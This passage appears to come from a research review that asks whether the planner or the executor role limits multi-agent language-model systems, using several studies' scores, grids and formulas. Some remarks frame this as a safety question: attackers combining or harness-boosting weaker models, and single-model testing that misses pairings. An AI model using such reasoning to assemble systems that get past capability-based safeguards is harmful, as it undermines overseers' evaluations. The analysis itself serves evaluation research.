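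Other results in the same study give some idea of how likely that is. Cai and colleagues also ran each model in both roles at once. When the 14B model filled both roles, for example, the system scored 36.55. The planner sweep has a score of 32.26 for the same planner with the 1.7B executor, so the larger executor added 4.29 points. Under the DeepSeek planner, the same change of executor raised the score from 39.18 to 40.68, a gain of only 1.50. The comparison is possible for four sizes:

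| Executor changes from 1.7B to | Gain when the planner is the same size as the new executor | Gain when the planner is DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.72 | 0.83 |
| 8B | 2.12 | 1.86 |
| 14B | 4.29 | 1.50 |
| 32B | 2.92 | 1.27 |

A better executor helped more than twice as much with the 14B and 32B planners as with the strongest planner. A strong planner seems to make up for some of its executor's weakness, perhaps by giving it easier questions or by retrying after a poor report. The executor sweep used only the strongest planner, so it probably understates how much the executor matters with an ordinary planner.

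These four scores for the 14B model form a complete grid, with an interaction of −2.79 points. If they came from separate samples of questions, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3 points. The true margin should be smaller because every pairing answered the same questions four times, but an interaction of this size could still be partly due to chance.

The fourfold difference also depends on including the largest model. If you start with 1.7B models in both roles and change only the planner to 14B, the score rises by 4.40 points. Changing the executor to 14B as well adds another 4.29. In that range the two upgrades look about equally useful, at least in this order. (The reverse order would need a 1.7B planner with a 14B executor, which is also missing.)

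Even so, the largest gain from a better executor in these results is 4.29 points, far below the 11.32 needed to reverse the ranking. If a strong executor added 4.29 points to the weakest planner, the planner's share would be 10.5 and the executor's 3.4. Planning probably mattered more in this system, but by a ratio closer to three to one.

### What the strong planner already knew

A better planner may have won because it had memorized facts about these questions. When Cai and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 3,869 questions without search, it gave an exact match 36.65% of the time. Running it as a single agent with a search engine raised that to only 37.24%. Qwen3-32B scored 18.58% without search.

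The researchers did not use DeepSeek to write answers for this reason, but they still used it as the planner. A planner that has memorised the earl's family can use those facts to direct the search, even though a different model writes the answer. It can request the right relative, identify a wrong report and stop at the right point.

Excluding the 256 questions that the planner answered without any search does not solve this problem. The results still include questions where the planner already suspected the answer but requested a search anyway. Judging by DeepSeek's score from memory, there could be many such cases.

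Memory probably doesn't explain everything. The 14B planner beat the 1.7B planner by 4.40 points, and the grandmother case was a failure to work out what a phrase means. But the largest step in the planner sweep, from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek, coincides with an 18-point jump in how well the model answers unaided. The result also held with GLM-5.1, a large model from another developer, as the planner. Paired with the 1.7B executor, it scored 38.92, almost the same as DeepSeek, so the effect is not limited to one model, although GLM-5.1 may know many of the same facts.

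Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the planner sweep with questions about invented people, places and events that exist only in the search collection. If strong planners kept their advantage, that advantage would have to come from how they divide up the question. This matters for dangerous tasks because memorized knowledge might help a planner approach a familiar kind of target but not a new one.

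### A small executor that learned to search again

The strongest evidence that execution was the easier role to fill comes from the fine-tuned 1.7B executor. Before fine-tuning the model, Cai and colleagues looked for what it lacked by giving the same 3,000 training questions to it and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger relative of the model used in the sweeps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash planned for both. The small model searched once and stopped in 99.83% of its jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched at least twice in 40.31% of its jobs because the first results were often incomplete.

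They then built a small training set to teach this habit. It included correct jobs that needed only one search, some of them by the small model itself, so that training would not damage what it could already do. It also included jobs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded with two searches but failed when limited to one, which filtered out pointless second searches. The final set had 2,168 examples from 1,591 questions. The small model learned only from the text an executor writes, not from the retrieved passages, so that it would not memorise them.

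Training brought the system's score to 41.81, level with the DeepSeek executor's, which has about 167 times as many parameters. The trained model also used 37% fewer tokens than DeepSeek in the executor role. With GLM-5.1 as planner, the trained executor scored 42.54 and the DeepSeek executor 42.13.

The training questions came from the same three large multi-step collections as most of the test questions, though the researchers kept the two sets separate. PopQA and Bamboogle supplied no training questions. The judge's score hardly changed on PopQA (46.70 before training and 46.21 after) but rose from 54.13 to 64.80 on Bamboogle. The Bamboogle gain suggests that the habit carries over to new multi-step questions, but that collection has only 109 questions.

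A model can be good at searching and still be a poor fit for the executor role. Qwen3-8B-SearchR1, which is larger than the trained 1.7B model and had learned to answer whole questions through search, reached an exact-match score of 41.51 as an executor but had the lowest judge score of all the executors, 54.55. It also used 2.2 times as many tokens as the 1.7B model. Cai and colleagues think it tends to plan again when it receives a subquestion that needs no further division.

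Cai and colleagues did not train the small planner because they thought that specialising it in search might damage its general knowledge and reasoning. They showed that training can remove the executor's disadvantage on these questions, but they did not test whether it could also remove the planner's much larger disadvantage. The planner's disadvantage may look harder to remove because only the executor was trained.

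### PEAR and the missing comparisons in office tasks

Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with tasks that require the system to change accounts, calendars and messages as well as find facts. Their benchmark, PEAR, has 84 ordinary tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging program Slack, 20 in travel and 33 in office work. In one task, the system must change next month's rent payment. In another, it must check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. A program checks both the answer and the resulting state of the simulated accounts.

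The researchers tested 23 pairings of a planner and an executor from the same model family, running each pairing five times. They concluded that weak planners reduce success more than weak executors do. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the success rate was 29.60%. Replacing the executor with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it only to 33.81%, while replacing the planner with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 48.56%.

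That comparison is slightly biased toward the planning view, because the strong planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro while the strong executor was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs of models in PEAR form complete grids, which allow a fairer comparison. Success rates below are percentages and effects are percentage points.

| Stronger and weaker model | WW | SW | WS | SS | Planner's main effect | Executor's main effect | Interaction |
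|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | 29.60 | 40.84 | 33.81 | 64.37 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 57.70 | 71.78 | 48.68 | 70.19 | 17.8 | −5.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 76.16 | 75.00 | 78.14 | 78.95 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Only the GPT-5 grid clearly supports the planning view. A stronger planner raised success by 14 points with the weak executor and by 21.5 points with the strong one. A stronger executor did not raise it with either planner.

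The Gemini grid looks more like a case where both roles must be strong. Improving only the planner added 11 points, improving only the executor added 4, and improving both added almost 35. The evidence that the planner matters more than the executor is the 7-point difference between SW and WS. Dong and colleagues call the error figure on each score a standard error in one place and a standard deviation in another. If these are standard errors, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5.4 and could be due to chance. The interaction, which is the gain from improving both roles beyond the sum of the separate gains, is 19.3 points with a standard error of 7.6, so it is less likely to be due to chance. In the DeepSeek grid, all the effects are small enough to be noise, possibly because both models could already do most of the tasks.

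PEAR's instructions also give the planner an unusually large part of the work. The planner must write a complete plan in which each step names a tool and the details it needs, such as the amount and date of a payment. The executor must then carry out the steps exactly in order. This leaves the executor little to decide, so the harness makes planning more important. A planner that gave its executors broader goals would depend on them more.

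### When a stronger executor does worse

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, the system succeeded on 68.95% of PEAR's tasks when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the executor and on 64.22% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both jobs. The difference is small but it appeared again in a separate experiment on memory, where Dong and colleagues allowed more rounds of planning and execution. They tried four arrangements of memory, and the weaker executor did better in all of them:

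| Who remembers earlier steps, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Gemini 2.5 Pro as executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither role | 24.47% | 27.26% |
| Planner only | 44.34% | 57.51% |
| Each role separately | 54.82% | 67.59% |
| Both, in a shared record | 48.98% | 79.57% |

When the two roles shared a record, changing the executor to the weaker model raised success by more than 30 points, a larger effect than the planner's main effect in any of the three grids above. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' general claim that the choice of executor matters relatively little under a strong planner.

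With GPT-5 nano as the planner, GPT-5 nano also did better as the executor than the stronger GPT-5 mini did (57.70% against 48.68%). Stronger executors may be more likely to depart from the plan they receive, much as Cai and colleagues suspect of the search specialist that kept replanning. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also handle PEAR's tools or formats badly for reasons unrelated to its role. Recordings of what each executor did with an identical plan would help separate these explanations.

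Stronger planners also sometimes failed to help. With Claude Sonnet 4 as executor, the larger Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80.55% as planner, lower than the 84.90% Sonnet 4 scored in the same role. A developer's model tiers therefore do not reliably indicate how strong a model will be in either role on these tasks.

### Is the planner's need for memory a need for strength?

Dong and colleagues also point to memory as a sign of the planner's importance. Across nine pairings, success was between 11 and 34 points higher when only the planner could see a record of earlier steps than when neither role could. Giving the executor its own record as well changed the result by less than 5 points in seven of the nine pairings. In the other two, which had Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, success rose by another 10 points.

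The researchers never gave memory to the executor alone, so nobody can tell how much an executor's memory would help a planner that has none. The search study also left one combination untested.

Memory is part of the harness, the software around the model, so a planner that needs memory does not necessarily need a stronger model. With GPT-5 nano as executor, GPT-5 mini succeeded 80.95% of the time as a planner with memory, while the stronger GPT-5 succeeded 75.14% of the time without it, so the better harness more than made up for the weaker model. If the same were true of a dangerous task, an attacker without access to the best planner might get further by improving the harness around a weaker one.

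### A planner-by-executor test from a developer

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, sometimes include tests of whole multi-agent systems. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a multi-agent score of 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. Such a comparison cannot show which role produced the gain.

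Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test that varied both roles. The company used an internal set of difficult search problems and tried two planners, Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5. Each planner directed executors of three sizes, Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The planners had no search tool, so they had to rely on the executors to search.

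With Sonnet executors, the system scored 66.5% when Sonnet was the planner and 85.4% when Opus was, a gain of 18.9 points. With Opus as planner, replacing Haiku executors with Opus ones raised the score from 87.0% to 92.3%, a gain of 5.3 points, though Sonnet executors did slightly worse than Haiku ones. Opus working alone scored 74.8%, which is 12.2 points lower than when it directed Haiku executors.

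The same card reports single-agent scores for the three models on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research within a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Opus scored 67.59%, Sonnet 60.36% and Haiku 52.53%. On this independent measure, the planner upgrade in the multi-agent test was 7 points and the executor upgrade from Haiku to Opus was 15. The planner upgrade was smaller but produced more than three times the gain, which makes this some of the clearest evidence for the planning view.

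Anthropic adds that the Opus planner's advantage held with all three kinds of executor. Strong executors therefore did not bring the Sonnet planner level with Opus, which partly fills the gap that the search study left.

But the planner in this test also combined the executors' findings, which sometimes conflicted, into the final answer. Cai and colleagues gave that job to a separate model. Without such a control, some of the 18.9 points may come from better judgement about the evidence or from already knowing the answer. The range of executors was also narrow. Haiku 4.5 is small only compared with Anthropic's other models, and it could solve more than half of the BrowseComp-Plus problems by itself. The test supports using a cheaper commercial model as the executor, but it is no evidence about models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

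## The view that execution holds the difficulty

People who think execution is the hard part argue that splitting up a problem takes general strategy, which carries over from one subject to another, while solving the parts takes detailed knowledge of each subject. For example, a novice can learn the usual stages of breaking into a computer network from a textbook, but still has to find a flaw in a particular program and write code that exploits it.

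Proponents also argue that execution has more chances to fail, because a planner might make five decisions in a task while its executors take five hundred steps. The CapaBench results fit this view, since upgrading the action module contributed 66 points in theorem proving and upgrading the planning module contributed about one.

### Planning and solving as separate skills

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) stated the argument from knowledge early and clearly. Anyone who understands the question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" can split it into "How old is Messi?" and "How old is Ronaldo?", but answering either one requires facts.

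In their system, the planner writes up to three subquestions at once and never revises them. The solver, their name for the executor, receives the original question with all the subquestions, answers them in order and then gives the final answer. The researchers tested the system on GSM8K (mathematics word problems), DROP (questions about a passage of text) and Bamboogle (125 two-step factual questions, here without a search engine).

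Before any training, they tried all four planner-executor pairings of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stronger model, and Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The search study left out WS, the weak planner with the strong executor. Scores are percentages, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Test | WW | SW | WS | SS | Planner's main effect | Executor's main effect | Interaction |
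|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.51 | 28.13 | 62.93 | 65.13 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 2.6 |
| DROP | 20.90 | 21.29 | 47.13 | 55.73 | 4.5 | 30.3 | 8.2 |
| Bamboogle | 29.6 | 32.8 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 2.4 |

A stronger solver added 20 to 36 points, while a stronger planner added less than 5. The planner's effects on GSM8K and Bamboogle are small enough to be due to chance. On DROP, which has about 9,500 questions, the effect is probably real, and nearly all of it appears with the strong solver.

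An even stronger solver made the planner matter less. On a smaller sample of GSM8K, replacing Vicuna's subquestions with GPT-3.5's raised the score from 57.0 to 66.0 when GPT-3.5 solved them, but only from 88.5 to 90.5 when GPT-4 did.

The design favours the solver, though, because it sees the original question and can work around a poor plan, as CapaBench's action module can in the shopping task. The solver also writes the final answer, so some of what the table counts as execution is the ability to do the whole task.

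### Training a small model for each role

Wu and colleagues then tried to close both gaps by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They trained one copy of Vicuna on the subquestions that GPT-3.5 wrote and another on its answers. In the table below, GPT-3.5 always fills the other role.

| Role that Vicuna fills | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5 fills both) | 65.13 | 55.73 | 54.4 |
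| Planner, untrained | 62.93 | 47.13 | 48.8 |
| Planner, trained on GPT-3.5's subquestions | 67.02 | 55.19 | 52.0 |
| Solver, untrained | 28.13 | 21.29 | 32.8 |
| Solver, trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 48.98 | 13.37 | 31.2 |
| Solver, trained with the correct final answers | 51.55 | 20.34 | 40.8 |

The trained planner came within 2.4 points of GPT-3.5 on every test and slightly beat it on GSM8K. The solver trained on GPT-3.5's answers fell short by 16 points on GSM8K, 23 on Bamboogle and 42 on DROP, where training lowered its score.

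But the planner had much less to learn. On GSM8K, it started only 2.2 points short, and training added only 4 points to its score. The solver started 37 points short, so it still ended up far behind after training added 21.

Wu and colleagues also tested each trained model on a benchmark it had not trained on, this time using models whose training had drawn on the correct answers. The planner trained on GSM8K scored 51.05 on DROP, and the one trained on DROP scored 63.15 on GSM8K. The solvers fell to 7.98 and 11.30, well below the untrained model. They concluded that planning skill generalises but solving skill does not.

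The solvers' collapse is clear, but the evidence that planning skill transfers is weaker. An untrained Vicuna planner already scored 62.93 on GSM8K, so training on DROP added only 0.22 points there. Training on GSM8K closed a little under half of the gap on DROP.

### Why the trained solver failed

The researchers explain this in two ways: a small model cannot absorb enough knowledge from a limited set of examples, and the trained solver sometimes mixed up answers to the subquestions with answers to the main question, because its training examples contained both. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The solver correctly found two bolts of blue and one of white, but a third subquestion repeated the second and led it to give a total of 12 instead of 3.

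They tested the second explanation by training new solvers to give only the final answer. On DROP, the score rose from 13.37 to 53.17 for solvers trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and from 20.34 to 72.55 for those trained on the correct answers. The small solver now did much better than GPT-3.5. It scored almost as well without subquestions, 72.29, so it no longer needed a planner. On GSM8K, the same change sharply cut the scores, to about 6, because the models could no longer work through the calculations.

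The large loss on DROP therefore came from the format of the training examples, and a small model could learn to solve those questions. The passage in a DROP question contains most of what the solver needs, whereas Bamboogle requires the solver to remember facts. This difference may also explain why Cai and colleagues could train a tiny executor to match a large one, since their executor had a search engine. How strong an executor needs to be may depend a good deal on how much of the necessary knowledge its tools or instructions supply.

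### Does an easily trained role need little ability?

A small planner that learns from a strong one still depends on the strong one's ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that planning is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire". They compare it to physics, where learning a theorem in class is much easier than discovering it from observations. Copying the skill took little compute, however, as the study's training runs finished in less than 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

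Planning was also simple in these tests, since three subquestions were enough and the planner never had to react to a failure. Distillation worked less well in a more demanding system. *AOrchestra* (2026) kept Gemini 3 Flash as the executor and varied the planner, which had to divide up goals and write detailed assignments. Accuracy was 80.00% when Gemini 3 Flash was also the planner. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as planner, it was 56.97% before training and 68.48% afterwards, so training closed half of the gap. The trained planner also nearly doubled the average cost of a task, from $0.36 to $0.68.

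Another experiment contradicts the execution view more directly. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) combined planners of 8 and 32 billion parameters with executors of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion on GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants. When the 8-billion-parameter planner wrote out its reasoning before acting, the system scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6, from the smallest executor to the largest. Without that reasoning, the executor's size mattered more, with scores of 7.9 against 13.3.

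A larger planner helped less than letting the smaller one reason first. This supports the planning view if a "strong" planner means one that reasons, but gives less support to the idea that it must be large. The scores are also low, so many of the questions may have been too hard for every pairing.

### Looking up numbers and adding them

The argument from reliability does not depend on specialist knowledge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to supply the plan and the knowledge, leaving only execution.

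The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. The experimenters then name words, and the model has to look up their numbers and keep a running total. In an example with two words per turn, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

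In the main experiment, models received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, from 4 to 27 billion, on 100 sequences each. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step.

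The models almost never had trouble when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty was in keeping track of the total while doing something else.

The models also became less accurate as the sequence went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that a model saw. With a completely correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made next, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

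Reasoning also let models take more steps in a single turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning got the total right at least 80% of the time for lists of up to 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly here, although Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete a million-move puzzle by giving each model a single move.

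### How small gains in accuracy become long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the longest task that the model can complete with a chosen success rate s, set this equal to s and solve for H:

p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives the results for two success rates.

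| Accuracy on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing.

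The same arithmetic affects how researchers choose strong and weak executors for a grid. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on short tasks look equally capable, but on a 200-step subtask the first would succeed 13% of the time and the second 82%. An independent test of executors should therefore include tasks as long as the subtasks they will receive.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Self-conditioning breaks the first two assumptions and makes real tasks harder than a model's first steps suggest. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but failed half the time within 15 turns, as would a model with a constant per-turn accuracy of about 95.5% or less. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes could do better than the formula predicts.

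### Who keeps the running total?

The same arithmetic applies to a planner, whose errors also compound over a long series of decisions unless it can recover from them.

Dividing the work also changes which model faces the problem that Sinha and colleagues found. An executor that starts each subtask with a fresh context doesn't see its mistakes from earlier subtasks. In their experiment, a model could continue for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns. But the system still has to keep track of what it has done. In a hierarchy the planner usually does this, which may be why memory helped the planner so much in PEAR. Ordinary software could also keep a running total without errors, and then neither model would need to be good at it.

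The addition task is therefore better evidence about a single agent, or about executors with long subtasks, than about executors that each answer one short question. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading descriptions of failed runs. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

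### What a supplied plan can show

Experiments that supply the plan show that execution can fail, but not that it is harder than planning. To compare the two, researchers would also have to measure how often planning fails when execution is perfect, ideally on the same tasks.

The study of web agents by Aghzal and colleagues, which found execution to be the main obstacle, has this limitation too. It covered 104 tasks, with about three subgoals in each supplied plan, and a model had to turn each subgoal into clicks, typing and other actions. GPT-5 nano's own plans were more often too detailed than incomplete. They left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of their steps had no counterpart in the human plans.

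The study tested only small, cheap models (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so it doesn't show how much a strong executor would have helped. Letting the model revise its plan once, after seeing what had gone wrong, substantially improved success. Replanning is the planner's job, so a better planner could have repaired some of the failures that look like poor execution.

Software can fix other failures of execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that executors built for a particular kind of plan succeeded on 92% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 48% for a general method of planning and then acting. The difficulty of executing these tasks therefore came mainly from using the wrong harness. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

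Models also fail at planning when it is tested alone. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems that take between 2 and 30 actions. The models failed to reach the goal in most cases, usually because they chose an action that was impossible at that point. The most expensive prompting methods cost 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. These results make it hard to call planning the easy role, but the problems differ from the addition and web tasks, so the failure rates do not show which role is harder.

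A fair comparison would start with a task whose correct subtasks and answers are known. Experimenters could give a weak executor the correct plan, then pair a weak planner with software that returns the right answer to every sensible subtask. Comparing the failure rates would show whether a weak planner or a weak executor does more harm. Questions that take several searches would suit this well, because experimenters can prepare the answer to each step.

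### Condensing a document and reasoning from it

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, varied the models in two roles in systems that handle long documents. The compressor reads the document and summarises what is relevant to a question. The predictor sees the question and the summary, but not the document, and writes the answer.

The main tests were LongHealth, which asks about the medical records of 20 invented patients, and FinanceBench, which asks about company reports. The compressors were Llama, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The predictors included GPT-4o and Llama models with 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

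| Upgrade | LongHealth | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor, from 1–1.5B to 7–8B | up to 3.1 times as accurate | up to 2.6 times as accurate |
| Predictor, from 70B to 405B | at most 12% better | at most 1% better |

Larger compressors also wrote shorter summaries, sometimes less than a quarter as long. He and colleagues conclude that developers should put their computing power into the compressor. A statistical model of the results gave the same ranking, with the compressor's family mattering most, then the compressor's size, then the predictor's size.

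A bad summary does so much damage because the predictor has only it to work from. For a question about when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease, one compressor wrote October 1995, although the record showed that he had already had a heart attack in 1989. The predictor repeated the wrong date. About 36% of the compressors' errors were wrong answers like this one, 33% were summaries with no relevant information, and 30% were summaries that left out necessary details.

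However, the comparison is uneven because the compressor upgrade starts with tiny models, while the predictor upgrade starts with a model that was already large. Accuracy did improve when the predictor grew from 1 billion parameters to 8 or 70 billion, and the gains leveled off only after that. The statistical model may understate this early improvement. If the researchers entered sizes as plain parameter counts, the step from 1 to 8 billion counts for only about a fiftieth as much as the step from 70 to 405 billion, where there was little left to gain.

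He and colleagues also looked for a way to judge a compressor without testing it with every predictor. They estimate how much a summary reveals about which document it came from:

information = average of [log p(summary | own document) − log(average of p(summary | document) over all N documents)]

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the summary after reading a document. The result is near zero if the summary fits every document equally well and reaches its maximum, log N, if it fits only the document it summarizes. By this measure, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen compressor conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

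A metric like this could reduce the number of pairings that researchers have to run, but it does not measure whether a summary is true. With only 20 patients, a summary that names the patient could score close to the maximum and still give the wrong year for his diagnosis.

### Are these the roles of executor and planner?

The compressor fairly closely matches an executor, since it reads a lot of material for one question and reports the useful part. The predictor in the main tests resembles the separate model that wrote the final answers in the search study. It is not a planner, because it does not divide the question, assign work or ask again after a poor summary. The results therefore show that reading is harder than answering from a good summary, but leave open whether it is harder than planning.

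One further experiment, on 20 research tasks, comes closer. The predictor wrote a research plan and eight search queries, each with a subtask. Compressors of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters extracted the relevant information from the search results, and the predictor combined their summaries into a report. This time, larger predictors consistently produced better reports. Larger compressors helped too, but one with only 3 billion parameters was enough to reach 99% of a frontier model's score at 26% of the cost.

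With planning included, the predictor's strength mattered again, and a small executor was nearly enough. But the predictor also wrote the report, and the scoring covered qualities such as depth and readability. GPT-4o could write up to 16,000 tokens, while the Llama predictors were limited to 4,000, so some of the best predictor's advantage may come from better or longer writing.

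## The view that the pairing decides, not either role

Hua and colleagues, who built the AgentOpt software for choosing models, think the difficulty depends on the pairing of planner and executor, not on either role alone. The planner's output is the executor's input, so a plan's value depends on what the executor can do with it. A weak executor may get stuck on a short instruction and benefits from exact steps. Those steps may keep a strong executor from taking a shortcut, whereas a short instruction lets it choose its own route. The harness also matters because it determines how much of the task the executor sees and whether the planner can skip the executor altogether.

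If this view is right, there is no general answer to which role must be strong, and tests of single models can underestimate or overestimate what a system can do. Two models that look harmless separately could work well together, and replacing one of them with a stronger model could make the system worse at the task. Evaluators would have to test planner-executor pairings, and there are 900 of these for 30 models.

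When each planner is tested with each executor, this view predicts large interactions between the two roles. In its strongest form, it predicts reversals, where a stronger model in one role improves results with one partner and worsens them with another.

### Eighty-one pairings on HotpotQA

The best-known result for this view comes from Hua and colleagues, who tested pairings of nine models on HotpotQA. They used the version that provides ten paragraphs for each question, only two of which contain the necessary facts, and they gave the executor search tools. The system scored 31.71% when Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, filled both roles. It scored 74.27%, the highest of any pairing, with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as executor. All nine pairings with Opus as planner ranked in the bottom eleven.

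The full results give each model's average in each role across all nine partners. The table compares these averages with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test that each model took alone. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, alone | Average as planner | Average as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8 | 31.9 | 62.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.7 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
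| gpt-oss-120b | 68.2 | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 51.0 | 60.3 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | 52.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.0 | 59.1 | 50.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.9 | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.9 | 62.8 | 49.2 |

On average, the model with the lowest GPQA score was the best planner and the model with the highest was the worst. In the 2×2 grid of Ministral and Opus, the planner's main effect was −37.7 points, the executor's was 4.6 and the interaction was −9.6.

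Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst executor, although it easily beat Ministral on both GPQA and the tool-use test BFCL (65% against 34%). Its score also depended heavily on the planner, at 26.63% under Qwen3 32B and 64.11% under gpt-oss-120b. Opus scored 73.02% and 64.59% as executor under the same two planners. Switching the planner from Qwen3 32B to gpt-oss-120b raised Haiku's score by 37 points and lowered Opus's by 8, the kind of reversal expected if the pairing decides the outcome.

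These results were also hard to predict. In one of AgentOpt's search methods, a strong language model recommends pairings based on descriptions of the models. The pairings it recommended averaged 34.13% on HotpotQA, while trying pairings at random and keeping the best one averaged 72.25%. The recommendation was right on GPQA, where a single model does everything.

The mathematics task, in which one model answers and another criticises, supports the same conclusion more weakly. Kimi K2.5 scored twice as high as Ministral on GPQA, but as answerer it averaged 75% across the nine critics, while Ministral averaged 87%. These averages are somewhat uncertain because Hua and colleagues list 14,961 runs, although 81 pairings and 200 questions should give 16,200. Opus's top score of 98.84% is impossible with 200 questions but matches 170 correct answers out of 172. If the missing runs were mostly on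 hard questions, some of the scores are too high.

### How much of the grid depends on the pairing?

You can test this view by predicting each of the 81 scores in the HotpotQA grid from only the planner's average score and the executor's average score. Any error in the prediction comes from the particular pairing or from chance.

The planner's identity accounts for 61% of the variation between the 81 scores, the executor's for 24%, and the pairing for 16% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). So a developer who knew how each model usually performed in each role could predict most of the results without testing the combinations.

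The grid provides much better support for a narrower claim, that a model's performance on other tests is a poor predictor of its value in a role. That still matters to anyone who sets safeguards by testing models one at a time. But it raises the question of why a model that can answer graduate-level science questions is so bad at planning a two-step search.

### Planners that did the work themselves

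According to the logs, Opus never called the executor in seven of its nine pairings as planner. It answered every question directly, without a search, and scored about 32% whichever model was the executor. With four of the executors, the score, average time and cost were all identical.

This is the bypass problem, and a simple formula shows how it distorts a grid. Let d be the share of questions that the planner delegates, e the success rate on those questions, and a the success rate on the questions that it answers alone:

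score = d × e + (1 − d) × a

A better executor can raise only e, and d multiplies any gain, so the executor's strength makes no difference when d is zero. This produces the interaction of −9.6 points between Ministral and Opus. Opus was 9.4 points better than Ministral as an executor when the planner used it, and that gain disappeared when the planner did not.

Other planners may have bypassed the executor some of the time. Hua and colleagues do not report how often each planner delegated, but their costs are a rough substitute. Opus is an expensive executor, so a planner that delegates often should cost more to run when Opus fills that role. The second column below shows how much the cost of the whole test rose when Opus replaced gpt-oss-20b, one of the cheapest executors. The third shows how many points the system gained when Opus replaced Qwen3 32B, a fairly weak executor.

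| Planner | Extra cost of Opus as executor | Points gained with Opus as executor | Score with Opus as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | $2.7 | 17.2 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | $2.6 | 18.0 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | $2.6 | 18.2 | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | $2.6 | 19.3 | 74.3% |
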